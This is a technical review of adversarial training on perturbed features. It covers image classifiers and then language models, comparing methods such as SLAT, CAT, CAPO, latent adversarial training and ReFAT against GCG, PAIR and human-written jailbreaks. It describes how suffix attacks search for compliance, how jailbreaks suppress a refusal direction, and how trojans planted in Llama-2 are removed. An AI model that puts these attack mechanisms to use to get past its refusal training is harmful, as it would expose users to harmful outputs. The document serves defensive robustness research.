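Some classifiers trained on perturbed features resist attacks on the input, but those that withstood AutoAttack with full access to the network had also trained on perturbed pixels. The fastest of these to train kept 44.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, four points less than a classifier trained with PGD-7, and took little more than a quarter of the training time. It remains unknown how much the feature perturbations would achieve without the pixel perturbations.

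### Reusing the previous batch's gradients

The cheapest method computes no attack at all. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, rely on the fact that every weight update already produces the gradient of the loss at each layer. Their method stores the signs of these gradients and adds them to the activations of the next batch:

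$$x_c^{t}\leftarrow x_c^{t}+\varepsilon\,r_c^{t},\qquad r_c^{t+1}=\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_c L^{t}\big)$$

Here c indexes the convolutional blocks, t indexes the batches, and r is the stored signs. The method rescales ε in each layer according to the range of that layer's gradients. The backward pass on each perturbed batch produces both the weight gradient and the perturbations for the next batch, so an update takes one full pass, as in ordinary training. After training, the network runs without perturbations.

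Each stored gradient comes from a different image than the one it perturbs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that the two images usually belong to different classes, so the perturbation pushes the new image's activations toward a wrong class. But the stored gradient points away from the old image's class, and moving the new image's activations in that direction may not make the new image harder to classify.

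Harmful directions apparently carry over from one image to another much better in the hidden layers than in the pixels. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied stored gradients from other images to the pixels alone, accuracy hardly changed. On a small network with ordinary training, applying the stored gradients to all layers cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.4% to 21.72% at ε = 0.1. FGSM on the pixels cut it to 41.58%, but the two values of ε have different units, so this does not prove that the attack on all layers is stronger.

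The method was meant mainly to improve accuracy on unaltered images. It raised the accuracy of a 56-layer residual network from 91.53% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10, and that of the older AlexNet from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet. Robustness was a by-product and was tested only with FGSM on the pixels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several sizes of that attack.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.1 |
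|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the pixels | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| FGSM in the hidden layers | 90.9% | 87.79% | 83.85% | 69.92% |
| Stored gradients | 91.2% | 87.95% | 83.84% | 68.37% |

Gradients stored from the previous batch did almost as well as fresh hidden-layer gradients. But against the largest perturbations, the network was nearly nine points less robust than one trained with FGSM on the pixels.

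These figures are weak evidence of robustness to a strong attack, because a network that has collapsed through catastrophic overfitting also does well under FGSM. A larger FGSM step is not necessarily a harder test. Teymourian and colleagues found that the FGSM accuracy of a collapsed network trained with a limit of 8 dropped sharply at a step of 2 but stayed high at a step of 6. The network had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes, which they call epsilon overfitting. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report no multi-step attack that could rule this out.

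One of their own measurements also suggests limited robustness. They measured how strongly a small network with two fully connected layers stretched input changes in different directions. FGSM training reduced the stretching in every direction, while training with stored gradients mainly reduced it where it was already weak. That may help accuracy on unaltered images, because the network stays sensitive to the differences between them. But the most sensitive directions, which an attacker looks for, changed least.

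### Fine-tuning against hidden attacks

Kumari and colleagues start with a PGD-trained network, whose later layers are still easy to attack on their own. On CIFAR-10 this weakness generally grew with depth, then lessened in the last few layers. Their remedy is to fine-tune the network on attacks at two places. Each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD on the pixels and compute the weight gradient on the altered images.
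2. Compute the activations of the unaltered images at one chosen hidden layer, and set the hidden radius from the average shift that the altered images cause there.
3. Run PGD on those activations within that radius and compute a second weight gradient.
4. Update the weights with a weighted average of the two gradients.

As printed, the algorithm gives the hidden attack 80% of the weight in that average at the setting that worked best.

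An update takes more computation than one of PGD training, because it contains a complete attack on the pixels and a hidden attack as well. If both attacks take r steps and the hidden one starts at layer l of N, the update needs about

$$r+r\Big(1-\frac{l}{N}\Big)+2$$

full passes. With ten steps and a hidden layer halfway up, that is 17 passes, compared with 11 for PGD-10. The fine-tuning is short, only two epochs on CIFAR-10, but someone must first pay for the full adversarial training. The method therefore adds robustness and saves no time.

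Kumari and colleagues also fine-tuned with PGD on the pixels alone, and with random noise in place of the hidden attack, to separate the attack's effect from that of extra training. The table gives accuracy under PGD-100. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones.

| Dataset | PGD on the pixels only | With hidden noise | With the hidden attack |
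|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Noise made little difference, so the gain depends on the direction of the hidden perturbation. It also depends on a thorough search for that perturbation, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 48.83% when Kumari and colleagues replaced the hidden PGD attack with a single FGSM step. The choice of layer mattered less. These results come from the best layer for each dataset, but choosing one of four layers at random for every update still gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10.

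Croce and Hein tested the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and measured 49.12% robust accuracy, 3.9 points below the reported 53.04%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, fell by 3.0 points to 44.04%. The fine-tuned network's advantage therefore shrank only from 6.0 points to 5.1.

Results from the individual attacks suggest that the gain shrank because some of what PGD-100 measured was specific to the cross-entropy loss. APGD on the cross-entropy loss left the fine-tuned network with 51.80% accuracy and the PGD-trained network with 44.75%. APGD on the difference of logits ratio left them with 49.15% and 44.28%. Square Attack was much weaker than the others at 58.20%, so there is no obvious gradient masking. Still, the fine-tuned network's 49.12% is about the same as the 49.25% that the ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues kept in the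 same survey with PGD training alone.

Kumari and colleagues also tried to exploit the weakness of the hidden layers by changing only the input. Their Latent Attack first finds a hidden perturbation that changes the classification, then searches for a permitted image whose activations are close to the perturbed ones. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.46%, almost the same as PGD-10 (47.41%). On MNIST it lowered accuracy further than PGD-100 did, to 90.78% compared with 92.52%.

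On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can change only the pixels apparently cannot exploit much of the weakness in the hidden layers. This fits the earlier point that a hidden ball may contain activations no permitted image produces. The comparison is not exact, because the attack worked best through layer 2 and the fine-tuning worked best through layer 11. If the fine-tuning did train on many activations that no permitted image produces, they were still useful alongside PGD images.

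### Perturbing the pixels and two hidden layers at once

Park and Lee designed single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT) to save time. FGSM needs the gradient at the pixels, and backpropagation has to compute the gradients at all the hidden layers to get there. FGSM discards them, whereas SLAT uses two of them:

1. Run a full pass on the unaltered images and keep the gradients at the pixels and at two hidden layers.
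2. Turn each gradient into a perturbation by taking its sign and multiplying by a step size.
3. Run the images forward again, adding each perturbation as the computation reaches its layer.
4. Backpropagate from the resulting loss and update the weights.

This takes two full passes, the same as FGSM training. The experiments use a 28-layer Wide ResNet, with the hidden perturbations added at the ends of the first two groups of layers. All three perturbations have a step size of 8/255 and no random start.

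SLAT computes every gradient at the unaltered images, so the perturbation at a hidden layer does not account for how the pixel perturbation has already shifted the activations there. PGD would correct for such shifts by computing a new gradient, which requires another full pass.

### The implied penalty on gradients

Park and Lee explain the method's effect with a first-order approximation. Let K be the set of perturbed layers, with layer 0 standing for the pixels, and let v_k be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activations of layer k. SLAT's perturbation at that layer is

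$$\delta_k=\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(v_k)$$

where η_k is the step size. To first order, each perturbation reaches the last hidden layer multiplied by the Jacobian J_k of the layers in between, and the effects add up to ΣJ_kδ_k. The loss changes by the product of this sum with the gradient at the last hidden layer. By the chain rule, multiplying that gradient by the transposed J_k gives v_k, so

$$L_{\text{perturbed}}\approx L+\sum_{k\in K}v_k\cdot\delta_k=L+\sum_{k\in K}\eta_k\,\|v_k\|_1$$

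The last step holds because a number times its sign is its absolute value, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values. For example, if v = (3, −1, 0.5) and η = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by 0.45, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of v (4.5). Training on the perturbed activations is thus roughly the same as ordinary training with an added penalty on the size of the gradients at each perturbed layer.

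The penalty matters for one-step attacks because FGSM extrapolates the loss along a straight line. If the loss surface bends inside the ε-ball, the FGSM point may be far from the worst one, and the network can learn to resist it alone. The error of the straight-line estimate for a small change e depends mainly on eᵀHe, where the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Park and Lee approximate H by vvᵀ, which gives

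$$e^{\top}He\approx(v\cdot e)^2\le\|e\|_2^2\,\|v\|_2^2\le\|e\|_2^2\,\|v\|_1^2$$

A smaller gradient norm then gives a smaller bound on how much the loss bends. On this account, the hidden perturbations keep the loss nearly linear, so FGSM remains a good approximation of the worst attack and catastrophic overfitting does not occur.

The least reliable step is approximating H by vvᵀ. In a two-class network, within a region where no ReLU unit switches on or off, the exact Hessian is vvᵀ multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 but 9 when p is 0.9, so vvᵀ is much too small for confident correct predictions. Even the exact Hessian misses the abrupt changes in the slope of the loss at the boundaries between regions.

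Plain FGSM training already includes the k = 0 term, which is the same penalty applied at the pixels, yet it still collapsed on the same network. Once the loss surface bends inside the perturbation ball, the loss at the FGSM point no longer measures the size of the gradient, so the penalty disappears just when it is needed. The derivation does not explain why the extra terms for the hidden layers would last longer.

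The measurements agree with the general account. After training, SLAT's gradient norms at all three perturbed layers were lower than those of the other methods, and its loss rose almost linearly in the direction of the attack. Park and Lee also saw the input gradients of FGSM-trained networks lose their alignment with those at nearby points just as robustness collapsed. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues recorded in more detail, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged only around batch 3,825. The loss surface therefore bends before robustness collapses, so the bending is a plausible cause. It is less clear whether SLAT prevents the bending through the gradient penalty or in some other way.

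### SLAT's robustness and the choice of layers

SLAT was tested in the same comparison as YOPO, which kept 32.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 62.5 minutes of training. The table reports accuracy under AutoAttack and compares it with that of PGD-7 training.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Minutes | Points below PGD-7 | Speed-up over PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.91% | 44.62% | 104.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 times |
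| CIFAR-100 | 59.56% | 23.02% | 101.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 times |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48.77% | 16.38% | 785.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 times |

Plain FGSM training collapsed on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison, and the hidden perturbations prevented this while adding about 4% to the training time. SLAT's accuracy under AutoAttack also varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 0.2 points on all three datasets. FGSM with gradient alignment, which directly promotes local linearity, was 1.6 points more robust on CIFAR-10 but took nearly three times as long.

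Further runs suggest that the hidden perturbations kept SLAT from collapsing. Reducing the FGSM step by a tenth left accuracy at 3.09% under PGD-50 with ten restarts. FGSM with a random start reached 3.90%, and adding the hidden perturbations raised this to 44.95%.

Their position matters a great deal. Park and Lee moved them to later groups of layers and kept the pixel perturbation in every version.

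| Perturbed layers | Unaltered images | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, groups 1 and 2 (SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
| Pixels, groups 3 and 4 | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pixels, groups 1 to 4 | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

When trained with perturbations only in late hidden layers, the network collapsed as it does under plain FGSM training. Adding late perturbations to early ones lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.5 points and brought no clear gain in robustness. Park and Lee conjecture that the early perturbations matter most because the part of the network above them includes all the later layers. But the step size was the same at every depth, so the late perturbations may also have been badly scaled.

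The comparison shows that hidden perturbations in early layers can stabilize FGSM training. It cannot show what hidden perturbations do on their own, because every version also perturbs the pixels. The direct test would be to train a network with the perturbations in groups 1 and 2 but with unaltered pixels, which Park and Lee do not do.

Adding noise to the input can also stabilize FGSM, without hidden perturbations. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) adds random noise of up to three times ε to each image and then takes one FGSM step from the noisy image. Unlike a random start, the noise does not count toward the perturbation limit. A 28-layer Wide ResNet trained this way kept 47.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.6 points more than SLAT, with about the same computation.

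The two figures come from different training set-ups, though. The noise paper copied SLAT's result from Park and Lee, whose PGD-7 network reached 48.65%, while its own PGD-10 network reached 51.72%. Each method trailed the PGD network in its own experiment by a similar margin, 4.5 points for the noise method and 4.0 for SLAT, so they are about equally good.

The noise experiments separately support the role of local linearity. At a perturbation limit of 16, three common ways of varying the training images (cutting out patches, blending images and pasting parts of one into another) left FGSM training at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while noise raised it to 21.24%. At a limit of 8, noise was also the only one of the four that made the loss more linear. A method that never perturbs the hidden layers directly can therefore produce the effect that Park and Lee say explains SLAT's success.

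### Training on hidden perturbations alone

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) left the pixels unaltered and fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for one epoch while using PGD to perturb the activations after the last residual blocks, just before the final pooling. An attack so close to the output takes very little computation. If training against it also protected the model from pixel attacks, it would remove almost all the extra computation of adversarial training.

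Casper and colleagues' experiment does not settle this, because they were studying failures that developers do not foresee rather than the worst change within a known ε-ball. They tested the network on 18 kinds of image alteration that were not used in training, and deliberately left out FGSM and PGD. For each method, they plotted accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy on altered ones and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Adversarial training on hidden features improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training on the pixels did. Most of the networks trained on the pixels became less robust to the unfamiliar alterations. Casper and colleagues consider it an advantage that hidden attacks can reach states no real input produces, because such states may resemble undiscovered failures.

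Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) vary the depth of the attack in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*. They freeze a trained 28-layer Wide ResNet and add an adapter, a small network that learns to filter the ResNet's features. During training, a ten-step PGD attack perturbs either the pixels or the features at one of three depths. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with training time relative to the version that attacks the pixels.

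| Where PGD acts in training | Relative time | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, computed without the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Shallowest hidden position | 100% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Middle hidden position | 63% | 92.6% | 67.5% |
| Deepest hidden position | 37% | 94.1% | 37.8% |

The times follow the pattern expected from counting layers.

These accuracies are not comparable with the AutoAttack results above, because Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the frozen network but not the adapter. AutoAttack therefore searched for images that fool a different network from the one being tested. Under a PGD attack with the same limitation, the pixel-trained version had 97.6% accuracy, higher than its 94.3% on unaltered images, so the attack was not effective. Wu and colleagues say that an attacker who also has the adapter reduces robustness to that of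 the frozen network, which would be close to zero if that network had only ordinary training.

Even under this weak test, robust accuracy fell by 55 points from the shallowest hidden position to the deepest. Differences in perturbation size may explain part of the drop. Wu and colleagues set the radius at the shallowest position to match the shift that pixel attacks cause there, but scaled the deeper radii to the average activation. They also found that a perturbation of a given size usually raises the loss less when it enters deeper in the network, so the models perturbed at deeper positions may have trained against a weaker attack.

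## How does perturbing embeddings or activations make adversarial training of language models cheaper?

Perturbing embeddings or activations reduces the computation needed for adversarial training of language models, mainly because a few gradient steps replace a search over text. Skipping layers saves little additional computation. The gradient steps still account for most of the training computation, and researchers have tried to reduce or eliminate them.

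### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model looks up each token of a prompt in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors pass through a stack of Transformer blocks. In each block, an attention module and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) each add an update to every vector. The attention module's update brings in information from other tokens. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream, and the model uses its final state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Latent adversarial training of language models usually perturbs the residual stream.

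Refusal training makes chat models more likely to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, distinguish wrapper attacks, which place the request inside a template, from re-writer attacks, which rephrase it, often with the help of another language model. Adversarial training aims to make models refuse harmful requests even when they are presented in these ways.

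### The cost of searching over text

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common text attack, appends a suffix to a harmful request and searches for suffix tokens that make a compliant answer likely. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token suffixes.

The gradient with respect to the embeddings indicates which token substitutions might help, but it is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidates, then runs the model on each one and keeps the best. Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step, and hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a complete attack.

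R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes but runs only five search steps per training update, which takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward computations per example. Five steps are enough because R2D2 keeps a pool of earlier suffixes and updates them instead of starting each attack from scratch.

### Ten gradient steps on the embeddings

To attack the embeddings, Xhonneux and colleagues add a separate perturbation to each token of the prompt:

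$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\ \dots,\ E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here E(vᵢ) is the embedding of token vᵢ, and the limit applies to the Euclidean length of each token's perturbation. The radius ε is a fraction of the average size of the model's embeddings, and the appendix lists fractions between 0.05 and 0.3. The perturbed vectors normally match no token in the vocabulary, so the attack mostly uses points that no text prompt can produce.

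The attack is targeted, which means that it steers the model toward one particular harmful answer ŷ. It repeats the following step ten times, where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

This method is PGD with a different objective. The embeddings come before all the Transformer blocks, so every step runs through the whole model.

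The training algorithm, CAT, combines three losses:

- The toward loss, −log f(y | x + δ), falls as a safe answer y becomes more likely under attack. The safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that."
- The away loss, log f(ŷ | x + δ), falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely under attack.
- The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, without any perturbation.

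Without the utility loss, a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven harmless examples for every harmful one. Even so, the away loss tended to dominate training, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. They therefore set a threshold for the toward loss and another for the away loss, below which the loss almost stops influencing the weights. (The formula printed in the paper weakens the losses above the thresholds instead, contrary to the description in the appendix.)

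### CAPO, a version without harmless data

The second algorithm, CAPO, replaces the three losses with a comparison between the model in training, θ, and a frozen copy of the original model, θ₀:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

h measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has raised the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model on the unaltered prompt, because attacking the original model too made training unstable.

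The loss is lowest at a finite value of h, which is 2 when β = 0.25. At that value, the odds of the safe answer are e², or about 7.4, times the original odds. Raising the odds further increases the loss, so CAPO keeps the model close to its original behavior without using harmless conversations. Every example in a batch can therefore be adversarial.

### What the 299-fold saving consists of

Generating a single adversarial example takes 20 computations instead of 2,570, which is 128.5 times fewer. The reduction over a whole training run is larger. The table uses Xhonneux and colleagues' counts, which weight forward and backward computations equally.

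| | R2D2 | CAPO | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 360 | 780 |
| Adversarial examples per update | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| Adversarial examples in the whole run | 64,000 | 23,040 | 6,240 |
| Computations in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 552,960 | 234,000 |
| Reduction compared with R2D2 | – | 299 times | 708 times |

The paper's headline ratio of 299 is therefore for CAPO, and CAT saves more computation. Like YOPO's speed-up, however, these savings come partly from shorter training. If R2D2 had used CAPO's loss and attacked only 23,040 examples, the ratio would have been about 107.

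The ratio also depends on how often the text search runs, because a training method can spread the search's computation over many steps by reusing its results. When He and colleagues compared the methods on text classifiers, they used a version of R2D2 that attacked 200 examples per round and then trained for 200 steps on a growing pool of results. Including the search, R2D2 needed about 22 times as much computation per training example as latent adversarial training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only five to six times as much on two smaller models.

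Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single attack step whose length equals the radius ε. By their formula, this reduces a training run from 552,960 computations to 138,240. The one-step 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as robust to GCG as the ten-step version and scored slightly worse on general benchmarks. This result is promising but preliminary, since they tested only one model and one attack. They also did not attack the one-step model's embeddings with more steps, which would have tested for catastrophic overfitting.

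### Moving the perturbation into the hidden layers

Casper and colleagues applied PGD to the residual stream instead of the embeddings. They got the best results by attacking layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, but attacking such early layers saves little computation. Under He and colleagues' method of counting computation, each attack step still needs a full forward pass, and only the backward pass can stop at the attacked layer. Attacking layer 4 of 32 therefore reduces the computation per step by about 8%. Reusing the stored activations below that layer would save a little more.

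As in Casper and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the aim is to train against failures for which no input is known. One example is a trojan, or backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Developers who do not know the trigger cannot include it in ordinary adversarial training. Perturbing hidden activations might set off the same internal mechanism without the trigger, so training could still weaken that mechanism.

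Casper and colleagues tested embedding and hidden perturbations on Llama-2 after planting eight trojans in it, each linking a keyword to a nonsensical sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples that did not contain the triggers. Their attack was untargeted, meaning that it only made the desirable text less likely. Hidden perturbations removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset, but worse with another. Each method entrenched the trojans in some runs, so a model trained this way may still contain them.

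Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attacker a target. For a harmful request with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, their attack minimizes

$$-\log P(r\mid\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid\delta)\big)$$

and the model then trains on the same expression with c and r exchanged. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, but this one has to make it comply. In their jailbreak tests, the untargeted version protected the model about as well against some attacks and much less well against others.

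The second term of this loss, −log(1 − P), flattens out as P approaches zero, whereas the away loss in CAT, log P, keeps falling. At P = 0.01, the first term pushes log P down only about a hundredth as strongly as the second. The first term needs no threshold, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that it gave a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

To train Llama-2-7B-chat to resist jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb its embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each hidden layer has its own limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The attack changes only the prompt positions, because it is optimized for a different answer from the one the model is trained on. Another loss preserves the model's normal behavior on harmless conversations, either by training it on the given answers or by penalizing changes from the original model's predictions.

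They also removed backdoors from five models, using only a rough idea of the unwanted behavior and no knowledge of the triggers. The attack perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make harmful answers more likely, and the model learned to prefer harmless ones despite the perturbation. The targeted attack here requires an example of the bad output but not of the input that triggers it, so it is less general than the method Casper and colleagues aimed for, which requires neither.

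Attacking several layers at once requires no extra passes, because backpropagation yields the hidden gradients anyway, as in Park and Lee's method. The relative costs that Sheshadri and colleagues report fit this:

| Training of Llama-2-7B-chat | Forward and backward computations, relative to refusal training |
|---|---|
| Refusal training without an attack | 1 |
| With perturbed embeddings | 9 |
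| With perturbed embeddings and four hidden layers | 9 |
| R2D2 | 6,558 |

The hidden attack needed over 700 times fewer computations than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, perhaps partly because a GPU can evaluate many of GCG's candidates in parallel, while gradient steps have to run one after another. The counts leave out the search for good settings. Sheshadri and colleagues tried different perturbation limits in every experiment, and they say that the method is hard to tune and that its results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

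### Removing one direction instead of searching

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the inner search altogether. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, start from earlier evidence that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. They estimate this refusal feature at each layer by averaging the activations at the last token of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. If r̂ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the perturbation is

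$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h+\bar r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The second term removes the activation's component along r̂, and the third replaces it with the average component for harmless prompts. For example, if a harmful prompt's component is 6 and the harmless average is 1, the change sets the component to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting the component to zero instead made the model perform much worse in small early experiments, probably because zero was not a normal value for it.

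During training, ReFAT makes this change to every harmful prompt in the batch and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to detect harmful requests without its most obvious internal sign of them. ReFAT also re-estimates the direction from fresh samples of prompts as the weights change. The estimate takes some additional forward passes, but the attack itself is only a projection and needs no gradient steps.

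The method depends on the claim that real jailbreaks work by suppressing the same feature. Yu and colleagues tested this with GCG, with two automated attacks that produce more natural text, and with jailbreaks written by people. In three models, successful attacks shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature, much more consistently than expected by chance. When they restored the feature to its average value for harmful prompts, the attacks almost stopped working.

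This evidence links the hidden perturbation to changes that text can actually cause, a link that a ball with an arbitrary radius lacks. But the evidence concerns average shifts in models before ReFAT training. Once a model no longer relies on that direction, an attacker may find another way to suppress refusals, and ReFAT does not search for such alternatives.

### What the gradient attack still costs

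Methods that keep the inner search still spend most of their computation on it. He and colleagues estimate this share at two-thirds for Llama-3.1-8B, which follows from their formulas. If the attack perturbs layer 4 of 32 and one forward computation counts as one unit, each attack step takes 1 unit for the forward computation and about 0.84 for the shortened backward one, so eight steps take 14.75 units. Everything else takes 7 units, for three forward computations and two backward computations that count double because they also produce weight gradients. The attack therefore accounts for 14.75 of 21.75 units, or 68%.

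To reduce this, He and colleagues compute the attack on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate:

1. Score each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and add up the absolute values over a small set of training examples.
2. Remove the quarter of the MLP neurons with the lowest scores.
3. Run the eight PGD steps on the remaining network.
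4. Add the resulting perturbation to the activations of the full model, and train the full model on it.

The score favors neurons that are active and affect the loss. The paper proves that the combined scores of the neurons left out of the surrogate bound how much attack strength it loses, but the proof assumes that the surrogate's gradient is an exact projection of the full model's.

The choice of neurons made a large difference in tests on Pythia-1.4B, which He and colleagues had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They measured how often GCG changed a correct classification. GCG succeeded on 26% of the reviews when the attacks used in training were computed on the full model, and on 33% when they were computed on the surrogate. When the researchers removed a random quarter of the neurons instead, GCG succeeded on 95%, almost as often as on a model with no defense.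 When they removed half the neurons by score, it succeeded on 89%.

They report that removing a quarter of the neurons saves about 20% of the operations in a training step, but their own formula gives about 15% for Pythia. The MLPs hold roughly two-thirds of a Transformer's weights, so removing a quarter of their neurons removes only about a sixth of the weights.

He and colleagues combine the surrogate with a weight update that takes less compute. They freeze the model and train only a small correction to the activations of the last 20 tokens at one layer. The correction has at most 0.02% as many trainable weights as the full model, and backpropagation for the update can stop at that layer. The table compares the combination with ordinary latent adversarial training on the film reviews. Operations are in trillions per training step.

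| Model | Operations, ordinary | Operations, combined | Saving | GCG success, ordinary | GCG success, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 31% | 14% | 33% |

The average saving is 29.6%, and in each case GCG succeeded more than twice as often. Applying the formulas in the paper's appendix to these totals shows that the surrogate accounts for less than half of the saving. It contributes about 11 percentage points on Qwen and 12 on Pythia, while a weight update that needs less computation contributes 16 to 19 points on every model. On Qwen, another 11 points come from attacking layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward computation. For Llama, the reported total matches the formula only if the surrogate keeps all its neurons, so either that run did not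 use pruning or the count omits its effect.

Measured training steps were 31.8% shorter on Pythia but only 12.7% shorter on Qwen. He and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction on Qwen to fixed overhead such as memory operations. Peak memory fell more, by 57% on Pythia and 74% on Qwen, which may matter more than speed to someone with a single GPU.

The loss of robustness varied by task. On a spam-detection task, GCG succeeded against the combined method 8% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary latent adversarial training. On very short prompts, where a ten-token suffix is almost as long as the prompt, these rates were 52% and 88%, while GCG succeeded against R2D2 4% of the time. Each test used 100 examples and only ten rounds of GCG, so a longer attack could change these results.

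All of these models were classifiers with two possible answers. He et al. expect the method to save computation on models that generate text too, because the attack and the weight update work the same way in those models. They have not tested whether the surrogate's perturbations are strong enough to train a chat model to resist jailbreaks.

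## Does training on perturbed embeddings or activations protect language models from text attacks?

Training on perturbed embeddings or activations makes many text attacks on language models less successful, even though the perturbed vectors don't correspond to real text. The protection is usually strong against adversarial suffixes and human-written jailbreaks, but less reliable against attacks that rewrite the whole request. After this training, models often give worse answers or refuse harmless requests more frequently.

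### Attack success before and after continuous training

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their two methods, CAT and CAPO, on the first 40 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
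| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Success rates for GCG and AutoDAN fell on every model. PAIR, which rewrites the request, still worked on most requests to Mistral and did as well against the CAT version of Phi-3 as it had before training. An adaptive attack that had succeeded on every request to Phi-3 failed on all of them after either kind of training. It also failed against the CAT version of Zephyr on all 39 requests on which it finished running.

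With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 points to the measured rate, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The larger drops are too big to be chance, and they depend on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss, GCG's success rate fell by 52.5 points with perturbations and by 2.5 points without them.

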